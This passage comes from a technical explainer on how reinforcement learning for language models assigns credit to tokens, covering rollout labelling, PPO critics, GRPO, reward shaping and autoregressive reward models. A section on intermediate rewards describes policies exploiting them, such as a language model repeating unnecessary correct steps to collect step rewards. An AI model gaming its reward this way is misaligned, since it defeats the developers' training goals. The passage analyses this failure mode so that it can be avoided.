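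The search cannot recover from a wrong verdict. Suppose the first half is correct, but the completer can finish correctly from there only 20% of the time. There is then a 17% chance that all eight rollouts fail and the search continues in the wrong half.

Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels with OmegaPRM, 75 times the 200,000 they obtained by labelling every step with the same amount of computation. Binary search alone reduces the computation by a factor of about four when there are 16 pieces. Much of the remaining gain presumably comes from storing the rollouts in a tree and starting new searches from them. Labels from the same tree share their opening steps, so 15 million of them contain less information than 15 million independent labels would.

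Accuracy improved by much less than 75-fold. Luo and colleagues had Gemini Pro write 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and a majority vote over the final answers was right on 67.2% of them. Weighting the votes by the scores of a reward model trained on OmegaPRM labels raised this to 69.4%, or 11 more problems. Weighting the votes by the scores of a model trained on the group's own step-by-step labels left it at 67.2%.

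### Giving uncertain steps more rollouts

Another way to save compute is to vary the number of rollouts $N$, since the variance of the estimate, $p(1-p)/N$, is largest when the chance of success $p$ is one half. In *FROM STATIC TO DYNAMIC*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with six rollouts per step and add more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. Steps with values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. They compare this with a fixed budget of 16.

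By the formula above, the standard error is then about 0.11 at values of both 0.5 and 0.1. With 16 rollouts everywhere, it would be 0.125 and 0.075, so the adaptive method gains a little precision near 0.5 and loses more near 0 and 1. This would be a bad tradeoff for hard labels, which have to separate a value of 0 from one slightly above it. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step, all its rollouts fail 48% of the time with seven rollouts and 19% of the time with 16. Ma and colleagues train on soft labels, where the lost precision matters less. Stopping once the results look clear also introduces a small bias, because a lucky or unlucky start can end the sampling early.

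### Whose chances a rollout measures

More rollouts reduce sampling error, but the result still depends on the completer. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCAN* that a reward model trained on rollouts learns the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a step. This doesn't establish whether the step is correct, because a weak completer can fail after a correct step and a strong one can repair a wrong step and reach the answer.

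Ding and colleagues measured both kinds of error on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Four completers, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, ran eight rollouts from each step. They counted the first step from which all eight rollouts failed as the predicted error. They also had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch, and called its success rate its self-confidence on that question.

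Predictions that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved. The stronger Qwen completer's late predictions were concentrated on questions it usually solved, which fits the idea that it was repairing the errors. The Llama completer's late predictions were spread more evenly. Labels were more accurate overall where self-confidence was high, and most of the misplaced predictions there were close to the true error, usually slightly after it.

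Ding and colleagues clean the labels using the completer's self-confidence, which is how often it solves a question from scratch. They keep questions where it is high, accept solutions with correct final answers as free of errors, and run rollouts only on the wrong solutions. They replace hard labels with soft ones just before the predicted error, where predicting the error too late would do the most damage. They also divide the success rate after a step by the completer's self-confidence and cap the result at 1. With a self-confidence of 0.5, for example, a success rate of 0.4 becomes a label of 0.8. This makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable, though they still describe chances of success.

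With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, the procedure used 6% as much inference compute as ordinary rollout labelling. The table shows how well reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Training labels | Number | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 445,000 | 28.9 |
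| Human annotations (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| SCAN, one completer | 101,000 | 56.8 |
| SCAN, three completers | 197,000 | 59.1 |

Ding and colleagues studied the noise on ProcessBench before designing the method, so its score there may overstate how well it works. The gain was small in a different test, in which reward models chose the best of eight solutions. The model trained with one completer averaged 69.1% over four sets of problems, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote and 69.3% for the model trained on human annotations. Two reward models reached F1 scores above 73 on ProcessBench after also learning from the judgements of much larger language models, which can assess a step directly instead of through rollouts.

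### Rollouts during reinforcement learning

If the policy completes its own responses, the completer's influence is no longer an error, because the training algorithm needs exactly the policy's own chances of success. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses rollouts in this way. It modifies PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that usually takes its values from a critic. The current policy writes nine rollouts from each boundary between reasoning steps. The advantage of every token in a step is the average reward of the rollouts from the end of the step minus the average from its start. The policy does not train on the rollouts, which are used only to estimate values.

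For the ten-step response above, this takes about 25,000 tokens, including the rollouts that start from the prompt, or fifty times the length of the response. The measured slowdown was much smaller, because generation is only part of an iteration, inference software handles many rollouts at once, and PPO has to train its critic. An iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. VinePPO also needed fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in less time overall. It was 1.51 times as fast with the larger model and 3.0 times as fast with the smaller, even though Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned the settings for PPO.

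Nine rollouts were enough to improve training, even though their average has a standard error of 0.17 when the success rate is one half. One reason is that the errors have no consistent direction, so they partly cancel when the algorithm averages its updates over many responses. Another is that many steps have values near 0 or 1, where rollouts mostly agree. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over 256 rollouts and found that 70% to 90% were within 0.05. An average of nine rollouts can't be that close to 0.5, since the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, so most of the accurate estimates must have come from steps with values nearer 0 or 1. On the smaller model, increasing the number of rollouts from one to three and then nine raised accuracy and shortened the time needed to reach a given accuracy.

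*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of a response, adds that the average is unbiased only for the procedure that produced the rollouts. Feeding a prefix back as text may not restore the model's exact state in the original run, for instance if the software splits the text into different tokens. The survey recommends reporting how much the results vary between repeated runs from the same point.

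### Completing every candidate

Training can average out the noise of single rollouts, but guided decoding has to use them to choose a token immediately. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) takes ten candidate tokens at each position, completes the response once for each and scores the result with an ordinary whole-response reward model. The completions come from a model already trained towards human preferences. This partly accounts for the guidance that later tokens will receive, which an average over the base model's completions ignores. The method then multiplies each candidate's probability under the trained model by an exponential of its score. In three tests, GPT-4 rated the responses as at least as good as the trained model's own in 70% to 77% of comparisons. The average reward under a trained model still differs from the soft value, because it leaves out the penalty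 for departing from the base model.

Transfer Q generates about 1.25 million tokens to produce a 500-token response, even with one rollout per candidate. The same number of tokens is enough to generate 2,500 complete responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. At each step, Transfer Q keeps only one token from its ten completions and discards the rest, including whatever made the winning completion score well. If ten candidates are equally good and the rewards of their completions vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will on average be 1.5 above the true value.

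*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) uses shorter rollouts. The model extends each of the five or ten most probable candidates by up to 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and a scoring function rates the extended text. With ten candidates, a 500-token response requires about 155,000 extra tokens, and this number grows in proportion to the response's length instead of its square. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that decoding is still slower than usual.

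The method worked well on short texts. When the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model had to write a sentence containing a set of required words, the method raised the share of sentences that included all of them from 62% to 80%. A 32-token rollout usually reaches the end of such a sentence. A rollout of that length can also be enough when the decisive words come early. On a set of malicious questions, guidance by a small reward model for harmlessness raised the share of harmless responses from 43% to 100%, perhaps because 32 tokens are enough to show whether the model is refusing. The same guidance lowered the share of helpful responses to ordinary requests from 33% to 23%.

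A long proof or essay is still unfinished after a 32-token rollout, so the reward model's score for it is unreliable. Always choosing the most probable token removes the sampling noise but produces only one of the possible endings. If a prefix leads equally often to rewards of +6 and −6, even a rollout that reached the end would yield the same one of those two rewards every time, although their mean is 0.

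## How does reinforcement learning turn one final reward into a signal for every token?

Rollouts from the middle of a response take so much compute that most reinforcement learning on language models doesn't use them. Instead, the policy writes whole responses, the reward model scores each one once, and the training algorithm computes a number for every token from those scores. PPO uses a critic to compute these numbers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic and compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. Other methods divide the reward model's score among the tokens before the training algorithm uses it.

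### The reward at each token in PPO

In standard PPO training, the token $y_t$ in a response of $T$ tokens earns

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T, \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T. \end{cases}$$

The logarithm is positive when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the base model does. At a beta of 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled is penalised by 0.069, and one whose probability has halved is rewarded by 0.069. These rewards equal the usual objective when summed over a response and averaged over the policy's responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes the per-token penalty as the standard protection against over-optimising the reward model. The single score at the end is the only information about which tokens made the response good.

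PPO then moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which raises the probability of each token with a positive $A_t$ and lowers it where $A_t$ is negative. (PPO also limits how much a token's probability can usefully change in one round of updates.) Several quantities can serve as $A_t$. The total reward of the response gives the right update on average, but Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that it mixes the effect of each action with the effects of all the actions before and after it. The noise therefore grows with the length of the sequence. The true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, but nobody knows it, and the algorithm has to estimate it.

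### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

The critic is typically about as large as the policy and predicts the final reward at every position. Its training minimises the squared difference between each prediction and the reward that the response eventually received. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$. The change in the critic's prediction across one token, plus any reward earned there, is

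$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the value after the last token is zero because nothing remains to be earned. Generalised advantage estimation adds up these changes from the current token onwards, with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Schulman and colleagues developed the method to train simulated robots to walk. Their formula has a second discount factor, which people usually set to 1 when training language models.

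For example, a three-token response might receive a final reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.5 for the prompt, 0.2 after the first token and 0.9 after the second. Without the penalty, the changes from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the final reward, are −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1.

| $\lambda$ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
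| 0.5 | +0.08 | +0.75 | +0.10 |
| 0.95 | +0.46 | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.80 | +0.10 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the token. The first token looks like a mistake because it lowered the critic's prediction from 0.5 to 0.2, but $\lambda = 1$ gives it a positive advantage because this response ended with a reward above 0.5.

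This noise averages out over many responses. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the critic is right, only one response in five still earns a 1 after this first token. The token gets +0.5 in that response and −0.5 in the other four, an average of −0.3. With $\lambda = 0$ the algorithm reaches −0.3 from a single response, but only if the critic is right. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.6 after the first token, the token would get +0.1 every time, and more data would not help unless it corrected the critic. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more harmful than noise, because it can make training settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

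The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the length of the response. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a change 100 tokens later counts for 0.6% of its size. At 0.99 it counts for 37%, but a change 1,000 tokens later counts for only 0.004%. So in a long response, the signal for early tokens depends almost entirely on the critic, even at $\lambda = 0.99$.

### Why critics are hard to train on text

A 500-token response gives the critic 500 training targets, all the same number. If the response contains a mistake and then corrects it, the prefix that ends in the mistake has the same target as the prefix that ends in the correction. To learn that their values differ, the critic needs other responses in which similar mistakes went uncorrected, because the same long prefix almost never appears twice in training.

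Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, divide the critic's task into knowing what earns the reward, which for a mathematical problem means knowing the answer, and predicting what the policy will do next. An ordinary critic has to do both from the prefix alone. *DeepSeekMath* gives a similar reason for abandoning the critic. The reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it difficult to train a value function that is accurate at every token. Lambert adds that researchers have no established best practices for training a value function from a language model. The critic also uses memory and compute comparable to the policy's.

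### One advantage for the whole response

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest. Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. In the three-token example, if half of the group had succeeded, all three tokens, including the first, would get +1. GRPO also moves the penalty for leaving the base model from the reward to the loss, which keeps the advantage calculation simpler.

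GRPO uses the group mean in place of the critic's prediction for the prompt but has no substitute for the predictions at later prefixes, so every token in a response gets the same credit. This uniform credit still has the right direction on average, as it does with $\lambda = 1$, because a harmful token appears more often in responses that fail. But the signal is weak, and a token's true effect becomes clear only after averaging over a great many responses. When half of all responses succeed, the root-mean-square true advantage of the tokens in a 500-token response is at most 0.022, whereas GRPO assigns each token about +0.5 or −0.5 before dividing by the standard deviation.

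The method also needs rewards to vary within the group. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the size of the group, the diversity of its rewards and the convention for computing the standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. For a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups of eight and 27% of groups of 64. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and training with uniform credit improved its 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

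### A critic with other rollouts in its input

In-Context Value Learning (Manvi et al., November 2026) uses a language model as the critic. Its input contains the prompt, the prefix and other complete rollouts of the same prompt, each labelled with its reward. The labelled rollouts show which answers earn the reward and how the policy tends to continue, information that an ordinary critic lacks. Their mean reward is an estimate of the value at the prompt. At intermediate points, the critic can compare the prefix with similar passages in the other rollouts.

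These rollouts all start from the prompt, so the same set can be used for every position. Thirty-one extra responses of 500 tokens add up to 15,500 tokens, while eight new rollouts from each token would take nearly a million. A method that samples groups of responses already generates the extra ones.

Manvi and colleagues built the critic from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. They sampled 32 rollouts for each problem in three math collections and trained the critic to predict the probability of a correct answer at each position. It uses one of the language model's existing outputs instead of a new final layer. Its training loss was lower than that of an ordinary critic or a critic given the correct answer, which identifies what earns the reward but gives no information about the policy. On competition problems, the prediction loss fell by about 10% each time the number of rollouts in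 the input doubled.

To measure errors by position, they took nine evenly spaced prefixes from each of 16 responses and estimated each prefix's true value from eight fresh rollouts. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Critic | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other rollouts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A critic that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.25, so the ordinary critic did worse than a constant prediction in the middle of a response. The end is easy for both critics because the response already contains the answer.

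The critic's input must not include the reward of the response it is evaluating. A critic with that information can predict the reward exactly at every position, which leaves every advantage at zero. More generally, any extra information the critic receives must be independent of the next token, given the prefix. A baseline that meets this condition cancels out of the average update because it shifts the credit of all candidate tokens equally. To test this failure, Manvi and colleagues trained critics with different inputs and compared their values on new responses with those of the full critic. The correlation was 0.57 for a critic with no extra information and 0.70 for one with the correct answer. A critic given the response itself and its reward reached zero training loss, but its values had zero correlation with the full critic's.

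They then trained the policy, also Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,024 responses. The table shows accuracy in percent on four sets of problems.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.48 | 72.35 | 45.55 | 80.89 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 | 58.05 | 84.95 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.29 | 78.90 | 55.08 | 83.76 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.46 | 71.50 | 47.81 | 80.38 |
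| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.56 | 79.75 | 57.42 | 83.53 |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.27 | 84.65 | 70.31 | 86.85 |

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ruined training with the ordinary critic but produced by far the best policy with the in-context critic, as the theory predicts for an inaccurate critic and an accurate one. At 0.99, the better critic made little difference. Manvi and colleagues attribute this to a high $\lambda$ relying on the observed final reward, but that reliance holds only for the last few hundred tokens of a long response. For earlier tokens, a $\lambda$ of 0.99 averages changes in the critic's predictions over roughly the next hundred tokens, which would also blur the credit assigned to any single token.

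The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the total of 1,024 responses leaves out the other rollouts in the critic's input, which were not available to GRPO. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so the ten-point lead over GRPO is about three problems, although accuracy rose on the larger sets too.

These results come from one model with 1.7 billion parameters, on mathematics, with rewards of 0 or 1. The critic stayed fixed, and Manvi and colleagues computed its values once, before policy training began. In a long training run, the policy would drift away from the behaviour in the critic's training data, and they haven't tested whether the critic would remain accurate. The long input is also a drawback, since 31 responses of 10,000 tokens each fill a context of 310,000 tokens.

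### Rewards along the way, and how policies exploit them

A developer can also try to make the reward itself less sparse by rewarding progress before the end. This has often worked badly. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer, with no penalty for moving away. It learnt to ride in small circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap.

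The same kind of loophole appears in language model training. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao and colleagues rewarded each reasoning step with a score from a step-level reward model. The policy could get high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. For example, if each correct step gets a reward of 0.1, restating the problem ten times gets as much reward as a solution worth 1.

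Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to the form of the added reward. They proved that a bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Riding in a circle then earns nothing when $\gamma$ is 1, because the bicycle pays back on the way out what it earned on the way in. They also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy look best.

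The condition is simpler for text. A prefix has only one possible history, so any set of bonuses can be written as changes in a potential, namely the sum of the bonuses so far. The condition therefore restricts only the potential at the end of the response. With $\gamma = 1$, the total bonus must be the same for every response to a given prompt. A bonus for each correct step fails this test because longer responses receive more. One of the remedies that Gao and colleagues propose is to reward the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

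A reward can fail the test and still be useful. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all later steps, so it depends on how many steps there are. In an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version beat the one with a single reward per response.

A reward can pass the test and still not help. Schulman and colleagues show that adding a potential-based bonus leaves the true advantage of every action unchanged, so with a perfect critic the bonus would change nothing. It can help only by compensating for the critic's errors, and it helps most when the potential is close to the true value, because the critic then has almost nothing left to predict.

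### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply this idea to an ordinary whole-response reward model. They read its output at every position, which takes no extra pass, and pay each token the change:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t}).$$

If the reward model outputs 0.2 for the bleach question alone, 1.4 after "No" and 2.0 at the end of the response, the opening word gets a reward of 1.2 and the remaining tokens get 0.6 in total. The rewards add up to 1.8, which is the final score minus the prompt's score. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so this scheme passes the test and the best policy doesn't change. The scheme equals the original reward plus a bonus whose potential is the prefix's score, with the potential set to zero for finished responses.

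The weak point is the prefix scores, which ordinary training barely constrains. Nikulkov measured typical jumps of 3 points from one token to the next. At $\lambda = 1$ these jumps do limited damage, because the rewards from a token onwards add up to the final score minus the score just before the token. Later jumps therefore cancel, and the earlier score acts as a rough baseline. At lower values of $\lambda$, later jumps only partly cancel. If a flattering opening raises the prefix score by 2 and the score falls by 2 fifty tokens later, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 leaves the opening with a credit of 1.85, unless the critic has learnt to predict the fall. The theorem guarantees that the rewards don't change the objective, but this guarantee doesn't cover an algorithm that gives less weight to later losses.

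On a question-answering dataset, Li and colleagues report higher rewards and better GPT-4 ratings than with PPO alone for all three base models they tried. The gains were smaller with RLOO, an algorithm that replaces the critic with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to RLOO's dependence on varied, good samples. Another possible reason is that RLOO lacks a critic, which can learn to predict the jumps in prefix scores and so remove them from the advantages.

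### Shares by attention and by sentence

Another way to divide the score is by attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a transformer's output at a given position. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan and colleagues take the final token's attention weights in the reward model's last layer, average them, and give each token a share of the final score equal to its average weight. The shares are all positive and sum to 1, so when a response has a positive score, every token in it receives a positive reward, even those that are mistakes.

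Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, but the theorem behind that method requires the potential to be a function of the prefix. Their potential is the final score times the share of attention on the tokens so far, and both factors depend on text that the policy has not yet written. The rewards for each response still add up to the right total, but PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, and the last token also changes the rewards of earlier tokens. For example, suppose one candidate for the last token leads to a score of 1 and gets half of the attention, so it receives 0.5. Another leads to a score of 2 but gets a tenth of the attention, so it receives 0.2. PPO would learn to prefer the first, even though the second leads to a higher score. Chan and colleagues often give part of the score at the end, as usual, which reduces the distortion. With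 an even split, the second candidate receives 1.1 and the first 0.75.

Experimental results for attention-based credit are mixed. Chan and colleagues found that it made training faster and more stable, but it did worse than plain PPO in question-answering tests by Li and colleagues. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a heuristic proxy for importance. It proposes using Shapley values from game theory instead, which credit each segment of text with its average effect on the score when added to different combinations of the other segments.

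In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether credit should be so fine-grained. People judge claims, refusals and instructions, which mostly span whole sentences, and a noisy score for a response may carry little information about single tokens. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives and records how the reward model's score changes. A formula from bargaining theory converts these effects into positive shares of the score, and a small network, trained along with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares enter PPO as limited adjustments to the advantage, so the shaping theorem doesn't cover them.

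Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting responses better than those of standard PPO in about 53% of comparisons and worse in 36.5%. The figures were 51.5% and 38.0% against attention-based credit, and about 48% and 43% against *SCAR*. Assigning credit only by token made early training less stable than assigning it by sentence, and token-level methods collapsed at higher learning rates. This looks like amplified noise, and Chen and colleagues don't show that the policy had learned to exploit the rewards.

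### Weighting the advantage by gradients

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, leave the reward alone and change how GRPO spreads its advantage. Their method, DATC, appeared in October 2026. It runs the reward model backwards once over each response to get the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. From this gradient and the policy's probabilities, DATC computes $d_t$, an estimate of how much the score would rise if the policy made the written token more likely. The response's advantage $A$ then becomes

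$$\tilde{A}_t = A\, w_t, \qquad w_t = T\, \frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{A d_u/\tau}}.$$

The weights average 1 over the response, and a suitable $\tau$ keeps them all at 4 or below. In a response that wrongly classified rainforest rain as "Tap water", the word "water" received a high weight and so a larger share of the penalty.

The shaping theorem does not cover weights on advantages, and these can change which policy training favours. For example, a token that leads equally often to advantages of +1 and −1 has a true advantage of zero. But if $d_t$ is positive, the token gets a larger weight in the good responses than in the bad ones. With weights of 2 and 0.5, its average credit is +0.75. DATC therefore adds credit for whatever the reward model's gradient favours. This helps if the gradient is informative, but the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, and replacing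 a word is a larger change.

It was informative in Hu and colleagues' tests. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, trained from a lightly fine-tuned base version. The last column is the score from the reward model used in training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of wins against reference responses.

| Training method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
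| Fine-tuning only | 7.00 | 3.15 | 6.53 | 3.75 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 | 10.87 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.93 | 6.14 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 | 13.35 |
| DATC, weights shuffled | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 | 10.73 |

Shuffling the weights within each response removed the whole gain, so the gain depends on which tokens get which weights. The gain was much smaller for the version of Qwen3-14B that already followed instructions. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 72.80% to 73.66%, an increase smaller than the standard deviation of 1.59 over three runs. DATC added 5.7% to 9.1% to the total GPU time, and it needs a reward model that divides text into the same tokens as the policy.

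RED did far worse than uniform credit here, although in theory it has the same optimal policy as GRPO. Hu and colleagues were testing RED as a rival method, and their settings may not have suited it. But if they used no critic, as in GRPO, nothing offset the jumps in the prefix scores, which would fit the smaller gains that Li and colleagues saw with RLOO.

When a program checks a response, the information behind its result can show which tokens deserve the credit or blame. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models against several such checks at once. For a database query, the checks test its format, whether it runs and whether it returns the right result. After sampling a response, they run the policy over it again with and without the information behind each check, such as the database's error message. The tokens whose predicted probabilities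 change most receive most of that check's advantage. If the query names a table that doesn't exist, the penalty falls mainly on the table's name. Compared with spreading each check's advantage evenly, this raised average accuracy on database queries from 67.3% to 68.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The method requires one extra pass per check and one shared pass over each response.

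## How does an autoregressive reward model learn token rewards from whole-response preferences?

RED, attention-based credit and DATC divide a whole-response reward model's score, or its effect, among the tokens. An autoregressive reward model (ARM) needs no such division, because its score is a sum over tokens from the start. In GenARM, the guided-decoding method of Xu and colleagues, the ARM is a second language model, separate from the one that writes the text. Its reward for a response is the log-probability it gives that response, which splits into one term per token:

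$$r(x, y) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term is a next-token reward that depends only on the prefix and the token, so it can be computed before the rest of the response is generated.

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss, with a scale $\beta_r$ on the two sums:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t}) - \beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})\Big).$$

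The method needs no token labels or rollouts. Xu and colleagues set the scale to 0.05 for HH-RLHF and 0.1 for UltraFeedback. For PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, which labels each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, they used 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness.

### One training step

Suppose the token log-probabilities sum to −2.0 for the "No" response about bleach and to −4.0 for the "Yes" response, and the scale is 0.5. The margin is 0.5 × (−2.0 + 4.0) = 1.0. The implied probability that "No" is preferred is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Differentiating the loss gives the push on each token's log-probability:

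$$\beta_r\big(1 - \sigma(1.0)\big) = 0.5 \times 0.269 = 0.134.$$

The step pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response, and pushes down that of every token in the rejected response, with this strength. A pair with a margin of 4 would give a push of only 0.009, while a pair ranked in the wrong order by a margin of 1 would give 0.366. The strength is the same for every token in a pair, whether it is the decisive "No" or a comma, much like the uniform credit in GRPO.

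Tokens get different rewards when these equal pushes act on the network. If both responses open with the same tokens, each of those tokens has the same prefix in both, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly and learning starts at the first token where the responses differ.

At each position, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then normalises the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Because of this normalisation, a push of 0.134 on the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ becomes a push of $0.134\,(1 - p)$ on its logit. A token with a probability of 5% gets a push of 0.128, while one with a probability of 99%, such as the last word of a set phrase, gets 0.001. The push is therefore very small for tokens that the context already determines.

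At the fork, both responses share the same next-token probabilities, so the terms that contain $p$ cancel. This leaves a push of exactly +0.134 on the logit of "No", −0.134 on the logit of "Yes" and zero on every other token. This suits the bleach example, but two essays might fork at "The" and "In", and those words would also get the full push.

Only other pairs can correct that. If "The" opens the preferred response in half of the pairs and the rejected response in the other half, the upward and downward pushes on its reward roughly cancel. If a word such as "respect" appears 80 times in preferred responses and 20 times in rejected ones, a net 60 upward pushes remain. This works only if the network generalises across similar prefixes, as a critic also has to.

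### Every reward has exactly one log-probability form

Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability does not, in principle, limit which preferences or best policies it can represent, even though log-probabilities are never positive and the probabilities must sum to 1. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the best policy, so they call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Their theorem states that every reward function is equivalent to exactly one log-probability.

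To show that one exists, take any reward $r$ and define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)}}{\sum_z e^{r(x, z)}}.$$

These numbers are positive and sum to 1 over all responses. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_r(y \mid x) = r(x, y) - \log \sum_z e^{r(x, z)}$, where the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. The chain rule of probability then factors $\pi_r$ into a product of next-token probabilities, the same form as a language model.

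To show that there is only one, suppose that $\log \pi_1$ and $\log \pi_2$ are equivalent, so that $\log \pi_2(y \mid x) = \log \pi_1(y \mid x) + f(x)$. Then $\pi_2 = \pi_1 e^{f(x)}$. Summing both sides over all responses gives $1 = e^{f(x)}$, so $f(x)$ is zero and the two are identical.

With the scale included, the same argument gives $\pi_r \propto e^{r/\beta_r}$. At a scale of 0.05, a one-point difference in reward becomes a 20-point difference in log-probability. Guidance that uses these log-probabilities is correspondingly stronger unless the beta used in decoding offsets it.

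An ARM's token rewards are unique, so they avoid the ambiguity that Rashid and colleagues found in the token rewards of whole-response reward models. In an ARM, the exponentials of the rewards for all possible next tokens must sum to 1 after every prefix. Suppose the scale is 1 and the bleach question has only four possible responses, each made of an opening word and one continuation.

| Response | Reward | Opening word | Continuation | Sum |
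|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No", then explains the gas | 2 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| "No", then explains nothing | 1 | −0.13 | −1.31 | −1.44 |
| "Yes", then corrects itself | 0 | −2.13 | −0.31 | −2.44 |
| "Yes", then recommends it | −1 | −2.13 | −1.31 | −3.44 |

Each sum is the reward minus 2.44, so the ranking and the gaps are unchanged. No other token rewards would produce these sums. For example, if the ARM gave both opening words the same reward and only the continuation rewards differed, the two "No" responses would have the same total probability as the two "Yes" responses, but their rewards require a ratio of 7.4 to 1.

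### What the ideal token reward measures

The formula behind the table follows from the same definition. For a prefix $s$, let

$$W(s) = \log \sum_{y \text{ extending } s} e^{r(x, y)/\beta_r}.$$

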